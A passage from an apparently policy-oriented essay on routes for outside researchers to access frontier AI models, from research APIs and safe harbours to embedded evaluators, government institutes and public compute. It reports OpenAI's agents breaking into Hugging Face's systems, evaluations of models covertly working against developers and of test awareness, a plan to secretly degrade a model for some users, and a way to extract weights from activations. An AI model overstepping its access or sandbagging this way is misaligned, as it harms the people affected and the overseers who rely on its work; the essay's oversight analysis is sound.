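| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it overstates industry's share of the field. But the academics relied on what was public, and none of the 25 interpretability papers used only an interface. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that whether they could do a project often depended on access.

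Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface that would identify exactly which model is answering, return token probabilities and keep old versions available. Researchers could also fine-tune the model and compare it with related models that differ in one respect, such as size. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) adds access to the base model, meaning the model before developers train it to be an assistant, and points out that a lab can offer this without sharing the weights.

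Such an interface would solve most of the problems outsiders have comparing closed models. But its core features don't include reading activations. An interpretability researcher told Bucknall and Trager that for this kind of work "you'd need everything".

Some labs have set up programmes that give researchers access to their models. Meta ran one for OPT-175B, open to researchers in universities, government and civil society, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. By 2023, OpenAI had a programme that subsidised researchers' use of its models, though a PhD student said that without credits it was expensive to collect enough answers for statistical significance. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) mapped such programmes across the industry and recommended that an independent body run one. Universities have benefited more from these programmes than from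 any other route that labs control, but they have mostly received cheaper black-box access.

A lab's terms of use can also hinder research. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to train competing models. In 2026 it planned to enforce this by making Claude Fable 5 perform worse for people doing frontier AI development, without telling them. It then withdrew the plan, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If the policy had been applied to a researcher by mistake, they could have published the degraded results as a finding about the model.

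Besides studying frontier models, researchers increasingly use them as assistants. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that outside safety researchers need the same models as lab employees because AI will soon do so much of the research work. If that is right, a group without access could fall behind even if it studies toy models.

### Protection for good-faith testing

Someone who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like someone planning one, so the company may close the tester's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, from a company or in law, not to punish people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* discussed the idea in 2024. Brundage and colleagues were still asking developers and policymakers for safe harbours in January 2026, which suggests that existing protection was patchy. Their proposal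 would protect only people who follow established good practice, and they want someone to remain liable when a test causes harm.

This route makes black-box work safer, especially for people without a university's lawyers, but it gives researchers no new technical access. It also doesn't require a lab to choose between applicants. Deciding who should qualify is difficult. Requiring a university post would exclude many capable testers, but accepting anyone who claims to be a researcher would protect attackers. Judging testers by their conduct would be better, for example by whether they told the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

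### White-box access through a controlled interface

Interviews and audits of deployed models need at least black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access has advantages, since the auditor sees how the system behaves in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that black-box tests can find failures, but a finite number of them can't show that there are none.

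Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of answers without pandering, though the classifiers may have been too weak to find the signal.

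Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access. Outsiders could run any white-box experiment through an interface, but they couldn't copy the parameters. In a variant, the lab would give them a mock model and mock data to write and debug their code on, and they would then submit the code to run on the real model.

Hiding the file of parameters isn't enough to stop someone from copying the model. Suppose that one step in a layer computes

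y = Wx,

where x and y are lists of 8,000 numbers and W is a table of 64 million parameters. Each recorded pair of x and y gives 8,000 equations about W. After 8,000 suitably varied inputs, a researcher has 64 million equations and can solve for every parameter. An interface that returns unlimited activations could therefore give away the model piece by piece.

A lab can reduce this risk by limiting what leaves its servers. Many interpretability experiments need very little output. To report the effect of suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness, a researcher needs only the rate of misbehaviour with and without the change, plus some sample answers. The interface would still have to check submitted programs, because a program can hide the model's parameters in results that look ordinary. Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

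Academics already use the National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart, which do much of this for open-weight models. Progress on closed models is slower. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that let one party test a model without seeing it and without showing the tests to the model's owner. So far the partners have tried this only on small systems that weren't in production.

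Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they could do through an interface that hides a model's details. One told Bucknall and Trager that some experiments, such as tracing which parts of a model cause an answer, could work without revealing the numbers inside the model. Another thought that any useful interface would reveal the size and number of the model's components. Both may be right, in which case labs would have to disclose some details. If they did, one interface could serve hundreds of university groups without requiring them to move to San Francisco.

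### Researchers inside the labs

Casper and colleagues also suggest bringing auditors to the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues borrow two more methods from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space where people can examine secret material. A clean team sees that material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest.

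Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show what deeper access can add. For one review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) also used non-public material, and still concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

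Outsiders need time as well as access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the two as separate things to negotiate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

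In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

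The METR team also works as a kind of clean team. METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the bottom tier.

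OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose tasks are much narrower than Altman's promise implied. The blogger thezvi sets out the assessors' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

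| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
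| Goodfire | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

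Three of these four tasks are mainly audits. Goodfire's is closer to research, but it serves the company first. Neither lab has named a university among its evaluators, and Anthropic hasn't named one among those it says it is talking to. Academics have mostly gained inside access by collaborating with employees. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, four of the ten papers co-written by academics and industry used the organisation's own models, compared with one of the 18 by academics alone. These collaborations can produce excellent science, but they don't provide independent verification.

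### Government institutes

A government institute could act as an intermediary between labs and universities. AISI already tests closed models, and it could host academics temporarily or could run experiments that academics design. Bucknall and Trager suggest a similar arrangement, in which a trusted third party would handle requests and enforce security. An institute doesn't need the lab's money, and it can build one secure facility so that each university doesn't have to build its own.

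Academics would give up some freedom in return for access. An institute may favor national security projects over basic questions about how models learn, and may keep some results secret. If it depends on a lab's voluntary cooperation, it also has reason to avoid upsetting the lab.

Recent rules do little to change that. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't specify what access is appropriate. In the United States, six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Neither is aimed at university groups that want to find out how a model works.

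### Public compute

Governments can also pay for computers that academics use to train their own large models. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024. The pilot offers researchers computing time and access to models and data. Federal agencies and companies contribute these resources, and the companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, so this route still depends partly on the labs.

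A public machine with 10,000 H100s, the size of the pool that a Swiss academic in the 2024 survey expected, would take almost three years to complete a frontier training run of ten million GPU-days. But at 40% of peak speed, it could repeat the training of Chinchilla in under two days, or train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about 18 days.

That would make controlled experiments possible at a scale no university group can now reach. Researchers could train such a model twice, once with and once without one kind of data, and publish every checkpoint. They have already trained single large models on public supercomputers. The BigScience project trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on a French supercomputer in 2022. Swiss universities trained Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion parameters, on their national supercomputer in 2025. Neither was among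 the most capable models of its time.

A public machine also has to be shared. If 500 groups split the 10,000 chips equally, each would have 20, five times what the typical survey respondent had. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that a released model isn't really accessible to people who can't afford to run it. By their figures, 20 chips would be enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, which takes at least 11, but not to fully fine-tune it, which takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 chips. So a government has to decide how often to interrupt hundreds of small projects to train one large model that they could all study.

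### Theft and trade secrets

A stolen frontier model could help a competitor or an attacker, and the lab couldn't get it back. Labs therefore have good reason not to send weights to universities, but less reason to refuse supervised access, since controlled interfaces and on-site work keep the weights on the lab's machines. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because labs constantly recruit from one another. But they doubt that, without new laws, labs could hold outsiders to security rules as firmly as their own staff.

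The risk of theft and misuse depends on the kind of access, and nobody has measured it well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of each kind as an open question. Universities may find security rules harder to meet than specialist evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, which could exclude many PhD students.

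Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to research than to audits. METR can judge many of Anthropic's safety practices without knowing the architecture of its models, but an interpretability researcher often can't describe an experiment without saying which layer it changed. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving sensitive details only to trusted researchers who agree not to share them, but concede that this would restrict what those researchers could publish. Labs could reduce the problem by opening older models first, because their architecture is less valuable. Academics would then be working behind the frontier, but they could publish their methods in full.

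### The lab's power over its critics

A lab that grants access can choose friendly researchers, reject awkward questions or delay a paper until it no longer matters. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

The best remedy is to take these decisions away from people the results might embarrass. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research decide which projects get access. Contracts could also give the lab a fixed period to request redactions, after which the researchers could publish. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. It can't publish a finding based on what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm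 a finding, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Readers still don't learn what the employee said, but they won't assume that Apollo Research found no problem.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and tokens. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators and already a business partner, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Academics who rely on company fellowships or compute grants have a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and the field to find ways to pay them that don't depend on the companies they audit.

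Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab depends on the lab for future access. METR's experience is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any evaluator five months after METR's unfavourable review. But Anthropic needed METR's reputation, and would lose little by dropping an unknown university group.

Employees may also be afraid to help outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals might make cautious employees less willing to help them.

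As long as labs decide who gets access, researchers therefore face a trade-off between independence and deeper access. A legal right to access would reduce this trade-off, at least for researchers whom a public body had vetted.

### Which universities would benefit?

Besiroglu and colleagues worry that structured access could entrench inequalities between universities. A lab that wants to limit its risk will tend to choose famous groups and former employees. Placements also favour people who can leave their teaching for months. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at even the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level would cost a million dollars or more. Few departments could pay for such audits themselves.

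Access through an interface is fairer because adding another user costs little. A public body could check applicants' security and the quality of their proposals, then choose by lottery among those who qualify. It would also have to pay for computing time and technical help, or the places would go to groups that already had both.

### One feature, two models

Suppose a university group finds a feature in an open-weight model that activates when a user says something false. When the group suppresses the feature, the model agrees with more false claims. The group wants to know whether a closed model has a similar feature. The two models use different internal coordinates, so the group can't copy the feature across and has to look for something in the closed model that serves the same function.

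1. The group writes 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user's claim is true.
2. It records the closed model's activations on half of the pairs and finds the direction that best separates true claims from false ones.
3. It checks whether the direction also separates the other half, which cover different subjects.
4. It suppresses the direction and counts how often the model agrees with the 500 false claims in that half. It then repeats the test with a random direction of the same size.

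The model might normally agree with 10% of the false claims, but with 35% when the group suppresses the direction it found and 11% when the group suppresses the random one. With 500 prompts, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points. The group could conclude that the closed model represents whether a claim is false and that this representation affects whether the model agrees.

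| Route | What the group could do | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Research account | Compare the two models' answers | Whether they behave alike, but nothing about the feature |
| Research account with fine-tuning | Give the closed model training that weakens the feature in the open one | Whether its behaviour changes in the same way, which is weak evidence of a similar mechanism |
| Safe harbour | Try harder to mislead the model, with less risk of losing its account | How robust the behaviour is |
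| Controlled white-box interface | All four steps | Whether the closed model has a feature that does the same job |
| Placement inside the lab | All four steps, and perhaps a study of checkpoints and training data | Also when the feature formed and possibly why, if the lab allows publication |
| Government institute | Ask the institute to run the four steps | The same as with the interface, if the institute has white-box access and can publish |
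| Public compute | Train large open models on different data | What makes such a feature form, but not whether the closed model has one |

A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the group found no such direction, the closed model might store the information in a more complicated form, or the group might have looked in the wrong layer. If the interface stayed open, another group could try a different method the next week, whereas researchers whose four-month placement had ended would have to ask the lab for access again.
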